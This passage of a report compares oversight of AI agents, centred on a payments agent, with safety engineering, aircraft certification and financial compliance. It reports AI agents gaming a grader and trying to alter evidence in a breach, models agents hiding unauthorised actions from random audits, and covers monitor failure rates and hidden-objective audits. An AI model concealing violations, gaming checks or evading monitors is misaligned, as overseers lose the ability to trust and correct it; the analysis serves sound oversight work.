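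Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet suitable where it is important to catch nearly every case. I would be more cautious about using them for estimates when violations are as rare as they probably are here. Suppose 85 of the wholesaler's 49,000 allowed payments broke the rules, and an AI screen catches 80% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 68 real violations and 2,446 proper payments. If the auditor believed the false-alarm rate was 5.2%, false alarms alone would seem to account for every flag, and the auditor would estimate that there were no violations.

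The screen is still a good way to find violations. Checking all 2,514 flagged payments would uncover 68, while a random sample of 2,995 would contain about five on average. But the auditor would also need a random sample of the payments that the screen did not flag, since a common-cause miss could be among them. The 80% figure comes from long records of agents at work, so it may not apply to payments.

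The cost of running AI audits is the smaller problem. In two simulated systems with several agents, *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) used a lightweight preliminary check to decide when to run a full AI audit. This cut the text the models processed by 82% in one system and 86% in the other, and the audits still detected the same harmful actions. The simulations did not include honest runs with legitimate but sensitive operations, which are a likely source of false alarms in practice.

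False alarms are expensive mainly because people have to check them. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, study this with a model of a regulator and a firm. The model assumes that:

- the regulator commits in advance to a method of detection;
- penalties have an upper limit;
- a firm that the regulator catches can pay to redesign its violation, and the regulator then has to detect the new version from scratch.

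The firm may comply from the start, offend until the regulator recognises the violation, or keep redesigning. Better AI monitoring can end the redesigning, but only if the regulator invests enough. With less investment, it may catch more cases without reducing total harm. The required investment rises if the firm can also use AI to redesign more cheaply. When people must review every alert and there are too few reviewers, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate.

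The wholesaler's numbers illustrate that last result. Suppose its clerks can review 1,000 flagged payments a month and take them in random order:

| AI screen | Payments flagged | Violations the clerks find |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, with 5% false alarms | 2,514 | 27 |
| Catches 100%, with 5% false alarms | 2,531 | 34 |
| Catches 80%, with 2.5% false alarms | 1,291 | 53 |

Halving the false alarms adds 26 violations, compared with seven for perfect detection. The wholesaler should therefore ask a supplier for both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and be wary of one that advertises only how much fraud its product catches.

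The comparison with regulation is imperfect because a regulator can fine a firm, but the wholesaler usually cannot punish a fraudster who changes the wording of an invoice and tries again. Jin and colleagues found that persistent redesign is possible even when the offender faces a limited penalty, so it seems at least as likely when there is no penalty.

### When random audits deter an agent

Besides measuring violations, the audit might also prevent some if the agent takes the chance of an audit into account. In the working paper *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, which has not been peer reviewed, Gans and Holden (2026) use an economic model to study when audits would have this effect.

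In the model, an agent decides whether to take an unauthorised action instead of an authorised one, and how much effort to put into hiding it, for example by rewriting a command history. The provider, which trains the agent, commits to random audits and sets how heavily the training objective penalises a detected violation. The agent understands these rules and correctly judges its chances of detection.

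Rare audits can then deter every type of agent if three conditions hold: evidence of the violation survives attempts to hide it, the agent cannot learn in advance which actions the provider will audit, and the provider can make the penalty as large as necessary. In simplified form, the provider must audit at least this share of actions:

gain from the violation / (chance that an audit detects it × penalty)

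Suppose a violation is worth 10 points to the agent and an audit would detect it half the time, even after the agent has tried to hide it. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the provider needs to audit 2% of actions. If the worst penalty is losing the 10 points, the required audit rate is 200%, so even auditing every action would not be enough. If the agent can easily erase all the evidence, the chance of detection is zero and no penalty helps. The provider would then have to make violations harder to hide or less rewarding, perhaps by giving the agent credit for stopping when it cannot finish a task properly.

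The model also implies that more auditing can make the remaining violations harder to find. The extra checks deter some agents, but they give those that still break the rules more reason to hide what they did. An auditor who finds fewer violations after doubling the number of checks therefore cannot assume that the agent has improved.

Gans and Holden apply their conditions to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's agents expected a check on how they had obtained their answers, but the penalty they anticipated was disqualification, so they could lose only the credit for the task. Most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model, so an honest agent would probably have received no credit anyway. The evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. In this account, OpenAI's mistakes were the small penalty and a grader fixed in advance, which the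 agents had a reason to study.

The wholesaler cannot use most of this, because it does not train the agent. It can keep evidence safe and draw its samples late, but only the model developer can write a penalty into the training objective. Gans and Holden acknowledge that even this penalty may not change which action the agent prefers. For an operator, random audits are probably more useful for influencing people than the agent. A supplier that could lose its contract over a bad audit has a reason to test its updates.

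### Who can judge a case, and with what access

The arithmetic above assumes that the auditor recognises every violation. If the auditor notices only 80% of them, 300 clean checks support a bound of about 610 missed violations instead of 490. An auditor may also wrongly flag proper payments. At an error rate of 1%, that would produce about 30 false violations in a sample of 2,995, so a second person should check every apparent violation.

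The best judge of a payment is usually someone who can see the wholesaler's records and telephone the vendor. The clerks know the most, but they cannot audit the escalations because they decided them. An accountant can judge most other cases from the paperwork, though some only become clear with time. A vendor may not notice for several weeks that its money went to a fraudster, so the auditor should wait a month or two before treating a payment as clean.

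The auditor should also reach a verdict before seeing the supervisor's decision or the agent's reasons. An Oxford and SaferAI analysis, described by Help Net Security, found that people reviewing an agent's code tend to accept the explanation that comes with it. AI reviewers have a similar weakness. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning, from its work on the Hugging Face breach, that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose records it was reading.

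The access an auditor needs depends on who the auditor is:

| Auditor | What it already has | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's audit team | The agent's design and perhaps its reasoning | The wholesaler's orders, delivery records and vendor list |
| Wholesaler's internal auditors | Business records and contact with vendors | The full log, a test copy of the supervisor and notice of updates |
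| Outside accounting firm | Experience in checking payments | The log, the business records and permission to contact vendors |
| Specialist AI tester | Methods for attacking AI systems | A test copy of the supervisor and its instructions |

Ghanem and Al-Bander analyse an invoice-checking example. In their strongest arrangement, an auditor is certain to catch an altered log or a duplicate invoice with changed payee details, but has only a good chance of catching a hidden instruction. An audit contract should distinguish the checks that guarantee detection from those that do not.

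An auditor looking for a deliberately hidden flaw in an AI judge may need much deeper access. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret objective and asked teams to find out what it was. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, in *Conflict of interest*, report that auditors succeeded only when they had both the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data. Neither the wholesaler nor its accountant could demand these from the AI laboratory. They could instead test the supervisor's behaviour, and use fixed rules for any payment limit too important to leave to a model's judgement.

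## How safety-critical software divides control and assessment

In chemical plants and aircraft, fixed rules set the most important limits. Engineers build a simple protective system, separate it from the complicated equipment it monitors, and have someone outside the design team assess it. The company that uses the equipment usually runs the protective system, while the company that built it supplies much of the evidence that it works. The main risk, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed, is that the official assessor may come to depend on the builder's staff.

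| | Designs the protective system | Runs it | Assesses it | Keeps the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | Plant operator and its suppliers | Plant operator | Someone independent of the design team | Plant operator |
| Aircraft with a safety monitor | Aircraft's developer | Airline or other operator | Aviation authority, using the developer's evidence | Operator, until an accident |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing | Airlines | US aviation regulator, partly through Boeing staff | Boeing for tests, airlines for flights |
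| Self-driving taxi under UK law | Company responsible for the vehicle's approval | Licensed operator | Government | Both companies, under rules still to come |

### Chemical plants

At a petrol depot, the ordinary control system reads a gauge and closes a valve when a tank is full. A separate safety system, with its own sensor and valve, cuts off the flow if the level becomes dangerously high. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies its ideas to chemical plants, refineries and similar sites.

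Industrial plants normally separate their control and safety systems to reduce the risk that one fault disables both, according to The 61508 Association (2017), an industry group. If both systems relied on one gauge and it stuck, the safety system could fail just when the plant needed it. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends physically separating the systems and using different technology in each. An agent and an AI judge from the same model family pose a similar risk, because one flaw could affect both.

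Suppliers also sell control and safety in one package, much as a developer might include a supervisor with its agent. The 61508 Association wrote its guidance to help plant operators act as an "intelligent customer" and check that such a package still keeps the two functions separate. The wholesaler could likewise ask its developer whether the supervisor is separate from the agent.

IEC 61508 grades safety systems by how reliably they must work, from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a supplier's guide, reproduces the standard's rule that a higher level requires a more independent assessor. The third column below shows what each level would mean for the wholesaler, assuming that 500 payments a month break the rules.

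| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Violations missed, at most | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 10% | 50 a month | Independent person |
| SIL 2 | Below 1% | 5 a month | Independent person or department |
| SIL 3 | Below 0.1% | One every two months | Independent department or organisation |
| SIL 4 | Below 0.01% | One every 20 months | Independent organisation |

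Where the table gives two options, the more independent assessor is the better choice if the designers have little experience with similar systems, the design is complex, or the technology is new. All three conditions apply to an AI judge.

Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of the real commands that exceeded a user's authority, so it would fall short of even SIL 1. The comparison is rough because, as HSE explains, the SIL percentages apply to systems that a plant rarely needs, while a system in constant use has a limit on failures per hour. The percentages also mostly describe how often equipment breaks, whereas the classifier usually misses a violation because it gets the user's intent wrong.

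Testing alone cannot realistically establish the higher levels. By auditors' sampling arithmetic, 29 tests without a miss would support SIL 1 with 95% confidence, but SIL 4 would require about 30,000. The standard therefore also regulates how engineers specify, design and check the system. A supplier that claims a very low miss rate for its supervisor should be able to provide evidence beyond test results.

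According to Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required*, the independent "organisation" in the table can be a company's own staff if their management and resources are separate from those of the people who built the system. ABB, another supplier, adds that IEC 61511 is more relaxed because it does not tie the assessor's independence to the possible consequences or the SIL. Independence on these terms depends on who manages the assessor, and Boeing's in-house assessors met a similar description.

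The plant operator runs the safety system once the plant is working. HSE expects the operator to maintain the system, test it periodically for hidden faults, and control who can change the software. Without periodic tests, a high-level sensor could fail in January and nobody would notice until the tank overfilled in June. A payments supervisor can be tested for hidden faults in the same way, by planting invoices that it should catch.

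A separate safety system can still fail if the companies involved do not tell one another how it works. In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in England, and the resulting explosion injured more than 40 people. *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), the regulators' account, found that the tank's gauge had stuck and that the separate high-level switch was not working either. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, and nobody had fitted one. The switch's designer had not made the padlock's purpose clear to the switch's installer or the depot's operator. Courts later fined all three companies and others involved in the site.

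The wholesaler could have the same problem if it splits the four powers over its supervisor among several companies. The security company might know that a blank field in the vendor list turns off the check for changed accounts, while the clerk who fills in the list doesn't.

### A simple monitor for a complicated aircraft

In aviation, run-time assurance means letting a simple monitor take over from software that is too complicated to verify fully. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) introduces the idea with an F-16 student pilot who passed out during a hard turn over Arizona. The aircraft dropped from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled it out of the dive.

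ASTM (2021), a standards body, describes the general method in its standard F3269. A drone that uses AI to choose its route could apply it as follows:

1. The AI, which the standard calls the complex function, flies the drone.
2. A safety monitor checks the AI's output, the drone's behaviour, or both.
3. If the monitor finds that the AI is malfunctioning or steering towards danger, it disconnects the AI.
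4. A simpler recovery function takes over and, for example, turns the drone around.

The monitor has to act before the drone reaches the boundary. Suppose the drone flies at 20 metres per second, the monitor checks its position every half second, and turning around takes three seconds. The drone could travel 3.5 × 20, or 70 metres, between one check and the end of the turn, so the monitor should intervene at least 70 metres before the boundary. A payments supervisor has an easier task because it can hold a payment while checking it.

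The method lets engineers concentrate their strictest checks on the monitor and the recovery function. Dutle, Muñoz and Crespo (2024) of NASA describe it as an emerging way to use AI and other unverified software in aircraft. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) requires the parts of the monitoring system to meet a level of assurance set by a safety assessment. An earlier edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), presents the method as a way for the applicant to give evidence to the aviation authority. The developer therefore designs the monitor and provides the evidence for it, but the authority decides whether that evidence is sufficient.

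An AI judge is hard to fit into this model because it may be as complicated as the agent it checks. The wholesaler's gateway fits much better because an engineer can read the rule on changed accounts, test it on every relevant combination of amount and account status, and show that it does what the wholesaler specified.

The F-16 system's designers also had to deal with wrongful interventions. They ranked doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way above avoiding the ground. The system therefore gives up some safety margin by waiting until almost the last moment to act, because pilots would soon switch off a system that kept seizing the controls during normal low flying. The same concern applies to agents, as many Claude Code users bypass their own permission checks.

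Run-time assurance also depends on having a safe action to fall back on. For most payments, the supervisor can hold the money, because a late payment usually costs far less than a stolen one. But stopping a coding agent halfway through moving a customer database could leave some records in the old system and some in the new one, so the operator would need to prepare a way to undo the move before letting the agent begin.

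### Boeing's staff as the regulator's assessors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its work. FAA (2026) describes Boeing's certification unit as independent and as representing the FAA within the company. Before the 737 MAX programme began in 2011, the FAA gave this unit more authority over testing, product standards and new designs. According to AVweb's *FAA Grants Boeing More Autonomy On Certification*, a new FAA office would review Boeing's internal reports and audit its inspection programmes.

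The FAA has good reasons to delegate this way. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft far better than a visiting inspector could, and the FAA would need many more specialists to do all the work itself. But members of the unit were still Boeing employees, and a delay to the MAX would cost the company money.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing intended it to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s in certain conditions. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a faulty reading made it push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. The crashes show that software with the power to intervene can be deadly when it intervenes wrongly, although MCAS was not a supervisor layer.

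Official inquiries found that the assessors lacked important information. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not given the FAA certification documents detailing that change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training said they did not. A panel of international aviation authorities had concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

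In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee found in September 2020 that four Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA knew about the test, and it found no record that any of them told the agency.

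Commercial pressure was part of the problem. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of responding delegated staff reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also criticised FAA managers for overruling their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. The FAA's formal authority over Boeing was therefore not enough to make its assessments independent.

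Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Its main changes to delegation were:

- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that can act without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf and give them advisers from its own staff.
- A company that interferes with those employees' work can face a civil penalty.
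- For critical new design features, the FAA must check the assumptions about how people will respond before it can delegate approval.

The last change is especially relevant to AI supervisors. A developer might assume that a clerk will read every escalation carefully, just as Boeing assumed that pilots would react within seconds. Someone independent of the developer needs to test that assumption with real clerks and a realistic number of alerts.

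The law did not end the pressure on Boeing's delegated staff. In January 2024 a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. American Machinist reports that in September 2025 the FAA announced fines of $3,139,319 for safety violations in the months around the accident. According to the FAA, a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the certification unit to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the member had already decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

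Boeing has since regained part of its authority, the power to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. Under an arrangement that FAA (2025) announced in September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued some of the certificates on alternating weeks. The FAA found that production quality was comparable whichever of the two issued them, and let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026.

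Alternating weeks was a sensible test because Boeing built the aircraft in the same factories throughout. But Boeing knew which weeks were the FAA's, and the FAA's announcement did not include the figures behind its comparison. The wholesaler could run a better test of a supplier that audits its own supervisor by giving the same sample of payments to the supplier and to an outside accountant, and hiding each one's verdicts from the other.

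The test is also weak evidence about the kind of assessment that failed with MCAS. As Airways (2026) points out, the decision does not mean that Boeing is certifying the MAX's design again. Checking that a factory has followed an approved design is easier than judging whether the design is safe. Similarly, a developer's staff might reliably check that the wholesaler has the correct version of a supervisor but not be the right people to judge whether that version is any good.

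### Two companies responsible for one self-driving taxi

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides responsibility for a driverless vehicle between an authorised self-driving entity and a licensed operator. The authorised entity has general responsibility for making sure the vehicle can still drive safely and legally. The licensed operator has to detect and respond to problems during journeys with nobody in charge inside the vehicle. The authorised entity's duties resemble those of an AI agent's developer, and the licensed operator's resemble the wholesaler's.

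Suppose a software update makes a taxi run red lights. The government could order the authorised entity to correct the problem, compensate other road users or pay a penalty. But it cannot sanction the entity for a traffic violation that the operator caused entirely by breaking a rule of its own licence. If bad software caused the violation and inattentive staff at the operator made it worse, the entity could still face a sanction. Each company therefore has a reason to do its own part properly.

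Some vehicles will instead carry a person who can take over, and the Act's rules for this handover are a good model for escalation. The vehicle must give the person enough time to prepare, keep driving safely in the meantime, and cope safely if the person does not respond. The person is generally not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives during that time, or for a later violation that happens because the vehicle failed to cope with the lack of a response. Under a similar rule, an unanswered escalation to the wholesaler's clerk must not release a payment, and the developer would be responsible if it did.

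Under the Act, a company also commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to provide such information when required. The company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions. Individuals can be guilty too, including a manager who agreed to the offence and a person the company had named as responsible for the information. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, or 14 years if someone dies or suffers serious injury in the kind of incident that the information would have warned about.

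If such a law had applied to MCAS, the simulator result would have been hard to leave out of a required safety report. Severe penalties could also encourage a company to send regulators more documents than they can review, or to avoid tests that might produce unfavorable results. The Act reduces the second risk by letting the government demand information and interview the company's staff, but the government still can't obtain results from tests the company never ran.

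Most of this is not yet in force:

| Part of the scheme | Status |
|---|---|
| Permits for driverless passenger services | In force since 15 May 2026 |
| Limits on marketing terms such as "driverless" | Due on 7 January 2027 |
| Safety principles that the government needs before it can authorise vehicles | Consultation on a draft closed on 9 September 2026 |
| Authorised entities, licensed operators and penalties for false safety information | Expected in the second half of 2027 |

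Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that applications for a pilot scheme opened on 22 May. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) puts full implementation of the regime in the second half of 2027. Until then, pilot operators need approvals under older laws, and a permit if they carry passengers, according to Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road*.

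The government issues permits for autonomous transport services, but Transport for London, the city's transport authority, can veto services in London by withholding its consent. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026) reports that the authority had set no date for its guidance on when it would consent. The assembly's transport committee wants the licensing power to move to the authority.

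Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reported in September that the city's first robotaxi service used ordinary private-hire licences, which require a human driver, and that no one had yet used the driverless permit route. There is therefore no evidence yet on how well the Act's carefully designed division of duties works.

### Flight recorders and accident investigators

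An airliner carries a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder. The airline owns and maintains them, but a state investigator takes custody of them after a serious accident. Under international rules, the country where the accident happened generally leads the investigation. The manufacturer can help interpret the data through its own country's representative, but it does not run the investigation.

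AI agents have no equivalent system. After the Hugging Face breach, outside investigators saw OpenAI's records only because OpenAI gave them access. Under the aviation model, a public investigator would first secure a copy of the records and then ask OpenAI's engineers to explain them.

Aviation investigations aim to prevent accidents, not to decide who should pay. US law bars lawyers from using the national investigators' conclusions in a lawsuit for damages, which encourages companies and crews to be open about their mistakes. The wholesaler needs its log both to prevent the next fraud and to recover the $18,400. It could keep these purposes separate by giving the log to both sides of a dispute, while agreeing that neither may use what employees tell the investigator as evidence.

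The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* would create similar investigators for self-driving vehicles. An inspector could order people not to touch or alter evidence, and could interview a witness before the police do. The inspector's report could include facts that imply someone was to blame, but could not give an opinion on blame. A government statement to the UK Parliament compares this plan to existing investigation branches for aviation and rail.

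Good custody does not help if the record is too short or does not exist. When the panel blew out of the Alaska Airlines aircraft, the cockpit recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody stopped it before it recorded over the accident. Congress later required new airliners to carry recorders that keep 25 hours. US investigators found that Boeing workers had removed the panel in the factory and put it back without four bolts. Boeing could not produce a record of the removal, and said it believed nobody had made one. A flight recorder could not have replaced that record, because the workers removed the panel before the aircraft flew.

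A good record also does little if nobody acts on it. Divers recovered Lion Air's flight data recorder within days, and it showed the repeated nose-down commands. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency allowed the aircraft to keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed three months later. The investigators had custody of the evidence but no power to ground the fleet.

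The wholesaler should therefore decide in advance who can suspend the agent when an audit finds a serious fault. If only the finance director can do so, and she promised that the agent would cut costs, the auditor's report may have no effect.

Many airlines routinely analyse recordings from ordinary flights, not just accidents, to find problems such as unstable landings. This is closer to what the wholesaler needs, because a payment to a fraudster may look like any other payment and, unlike a plane crash, go unnoticed.

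### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Aviation and plant monitors usually enforce limits that engineers can measure and that change slowly, such as the height of a mountain or a tank's safe level, which changes only if someone alters the tank or its contents. The wholesaler's $10,000 limit is almost as clear. But two sensible people could disagree about whether an instruction to "clean up" some code covers deleting an old file. Proving that a monitor enforces a rule correctly does not settle what a vague rule means.

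Frequent updates are a smaller problem for supervisors with fixed rules than for AI judges. Fixed rules do not depend on how the supervised software works, so the wholesaler's gateway could go on enforcing the $10,000 limit after a new model replaces the old one. The new model might still expose a gap in the rules, for example by splitting payments in a way the old one never did. With an AI judge, an update can change the supervisor's own behaviour too, so a three-month assessment would be little use if the judge changes every two weeks.

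Another difference is that a supervisor faces attackers. Failure rates make sense for a level sensor because its failures are not timed to cause the most damage. But a fraudster who finds one invoice that gets past the supervisor can send a hundred like it, so a supervisor that misses 1% of varied test cases could miss every case in a real attack.

Agents also have far fewer official assessors than aircraft. An aircraft needs approval before it carries passengers, but no regulator has to approve the wholesaler's payments agent. Copying aviation's full system would probably cost more than the fraud it prevented, and might leave only the largest suppliers able to sell supervisors.

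The wholesaler can still copy the separation between a simple monitor and complicated software. It could keep a small set of fixed rules covering the vendor list, the $10,000 limit and a maximum daily total, and have an independent person check every change to them. An AI judge could then hold other payments that look suspicious, but never release one that the fixed rules had stopped. A bad update to the judge might let through more of the frauds that only the judge could catch, or block more honest vendors, but it could not raise the maximum daily total. This works less well for a coding agent, because many of its supervisor's decisions depend on what the user meant.

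## How financial compliance divides control and audit

US securities law already requires something close to the wholesaler's fixed rules. A broker has to check every order against preset limits before it reaches a stock exchange, and must control those checks itself even if another company wrote the software. Banks have to monitor transactions for money laundering and have someone independent test the monitoring. Both systems have failed expensively. Knight Capital, a broker, controlled its own checks and lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, and TD Bank left 92% of its transactions out of its automated monitoring for six years.

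### Checks before an order reaches the exchange

By 2010 some brokers were letting large customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier. The broker was legally responsible for these orders but might not see them until after the trade. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, illustrated the danger in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). A faulty program that sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would send $720 million of orders in two minutes.

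That document introduced Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. Its text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires controls that are reasonably designed to:

- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit;
- reject orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates;
- reject orders for securities that the customer may not trade, or that break other rules that apply before an order goes in;
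- restrict the trading system to people and accounts the broker has approved;
- send the broker's surveillance staff an immediate report of each completed trade.

The credit and capital limits apply to running totals, so a customer cannot get round them by splitting an order.

The broker has to stop a bad order before it reaches the exchange. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) rejects systems that let the order through and immediately try to cancel it, because the exchange might execute it first. After a limit has stopped an order, the broker may raise the limit if it follows its own procedures and records the reason. The rule covers orders from people and from computer programs, so it should also cover an AI agent that trades through a broker.

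### What "direct and exclusive control" means

The broker must keep these checks under its "direct and exclusive control", so customers do not police their own trading. The SEC reasoned that the broker is responsible for all trading under its identifier and is the first to suffer if a customer cannot pay its losses.

Control does not mean writing the software. The SEC lets brokers divide the work like this:

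| Task | Who may do it |
|---|---|
| Design, build and host the software | A supplier that is independent of the customer |
| Maintain and upgrade it | The same supplier, if the broker examines the changes |
| Watch the checks in real time | The broker, with a supplier's help if it wants |
| Change a limit | The broker, or the supplier on the broker's specific instruction each time |
| Answer for a failure | The broker |

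The supplier has to be independent of the customer in substance, so a company that the customer does not own could still fail this test if the two have a significant business relationship. The broker also cannot simply accept a supplier's word that its software works, even if the supplier is a stock exchange. Customers may add stricter checks, but the broker cannot rely on those checks.

The wholesaler is most like the broker, because the payments leave its account and it owes the vendors. The agent's developer is most like the customer, because its product generates the requests. Under the SEC's test, the wholesaler could buy a supervisor from the security company but not from the agent's developer. This comparison is a little unfair to the developer, because a software developer gains almost nothing from any single payment, whereas a hedge fund may profit directly from a trade that its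 broker should have blocked.

The SEC allows one exception. Suppose a small brokerage sends its clients' orders through a larger broker that has access to the exchange. The larger broker may see only one combined account, while the small one knows which clients are barred from trading certain shares. The larger broker can assign the small one, by written contract, the checks that depend on this knowledge. It must first investigate whether the small brokerage can do the job, and then keep reviewing its performance. The larger broker remains responsible for the result, and it can never hand over the credit and capital limits.

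This is a sensible way to split a supervisor's work. The wholesaler could let the developer's software judge whether the agent had misunderstood an instruction, since the developer knows the model better. The wholesaler would keep control of the $10,000 limit and the daily maximum.

The rule relies first on the broker to audit its own controls. The broker must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises brokers under the SEC's oversight, also inspects them. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes firms that relied on suppliers' tools without understanding how they worked, and firms that let a trading venue set their financial limits. These firms were legally responsible for the checks but had little control over them. A wholesaler that accepted every default setting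 in its supervisor would be in much the same position.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

In the summer of 2012 Knight was updating its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what went wrong:

1. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work.
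2. The eighth server still held code for a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched this function on.
3. The old function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight had moved the step that counted completed shares, and had not retested the function afterwards.
4. On 1 August 2012, the eighth server received orders with the reused setting. It ran the old code and kept sending orders to the market without counting the trades it had already made.

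Over 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. The loss came to about $10 million a minute.

Knight had checks on orders entering the router but not enough on those leaving it, and the SEC noted that Knight did not compare the two. The unexplained shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding that limit did not stop any orders. Knight relied on staff to watch a screen that lagged when trading was heavy and did not show the limits. Knight also had no written procedure for such an incident. Its engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old function too.

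Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about a router error before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

The wholesaler should therefore put the last check on the connection between the gateway and the bank. If the gateway approves 212 payments, that connection should be unable to send 213. It should also enforce the daily maximum by automatically blocking further payments once the maximum is reached, not just displaying a warning.

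Knight's own reviews had missed the problem. Its compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data in the live market. It fixed that fault without looking for similar ones. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake, but eight senior employees had already signed a report with a similar mistake. An executive's signature is therefore weak evidence that anyone has tested the controls.

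Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. It agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. Knight paid the consultant, but the SEC's staff could object to the choice, and the consultant had to send the report to Knight and the SEC at the same time. Knight therefore had less opportunity to choose a lenient auditor or hide a bad result than Gujarat's factories did.

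Knight bore the trading loss, which was about 38 times the penalty, yet it had not connected its limits to its trading system. This weakens one part of the case for the operator, that a company will set its limits carefully if its own money is at risk.

### Money-laundering checks and the missing 92%

Banks have to look for signs of money laundering and report suspicious activity to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Their software compares transactions with set patterns, called scenarios, such as large cash deposits over a few days. A match raises an alert, and an analyst decides whether to investigate further or file a report. Unlike a supervisor layer, this software usually checks transactions after they have gone through.

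Banks run the monitoring, and the law requires an independent audit function to test it. The testers can be internal auditors or an outside firm, as long as they do not run the programme they are testing. Banks often buy the monitoring software, but US bank regulators told them in joint guidance in June 2023 that using a supplier does not reduce their responsibility to comply with the law.

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, shows how much an arrangement like this can miss. The bank pleaded guilty in October 2024. According to the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true, TD's automated system did not monitor 92% of transactions by number, or 74% by value, between January 2018 and April 2024. These 14.6 billion unmonitored transactions were worth $18.3 trillion and included most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing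 house, the network US companies commonly use to pay wages and suppliers.

Many of these transactions were low-risk, and the ones TD did monitor were about four times as large on average. But a monitoring system cannot catch anything in the transactions it never receives. The table shows what the same gap would do to the wholesaler's supervisor, if the month's 500 improper payments were spread evenly across all 50,000:

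| | Checks every payment, misses 17% of violations | Checks 8% of payments, misses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Payments checked | 50,000 | 4,000 |
| Violations among them | 500 | 40 |
| Violations caught | 415 | 40 |

The perfect supervisor catches less than a tenth as many violations. A supplier's published miss rate would not reveal this, because it would cover only payments that the supervisor checked.

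Some of TD's monitoring coverage was only nominal. The bank began offering Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, in 2017 but did not monitor it until 2020. It then added Zelle to two monitoring scenarios designed for wire transfers, which flagged more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers within five days. Zelle customers could send no more than $10,000 in 30 days, and the Justice Department concluded that the scenarios targeted activity that effectively could not happen on Zelle. In July 2021, TD executives nevertheless told bank examiners that the bank was using these scenarios to monitor Zelle.

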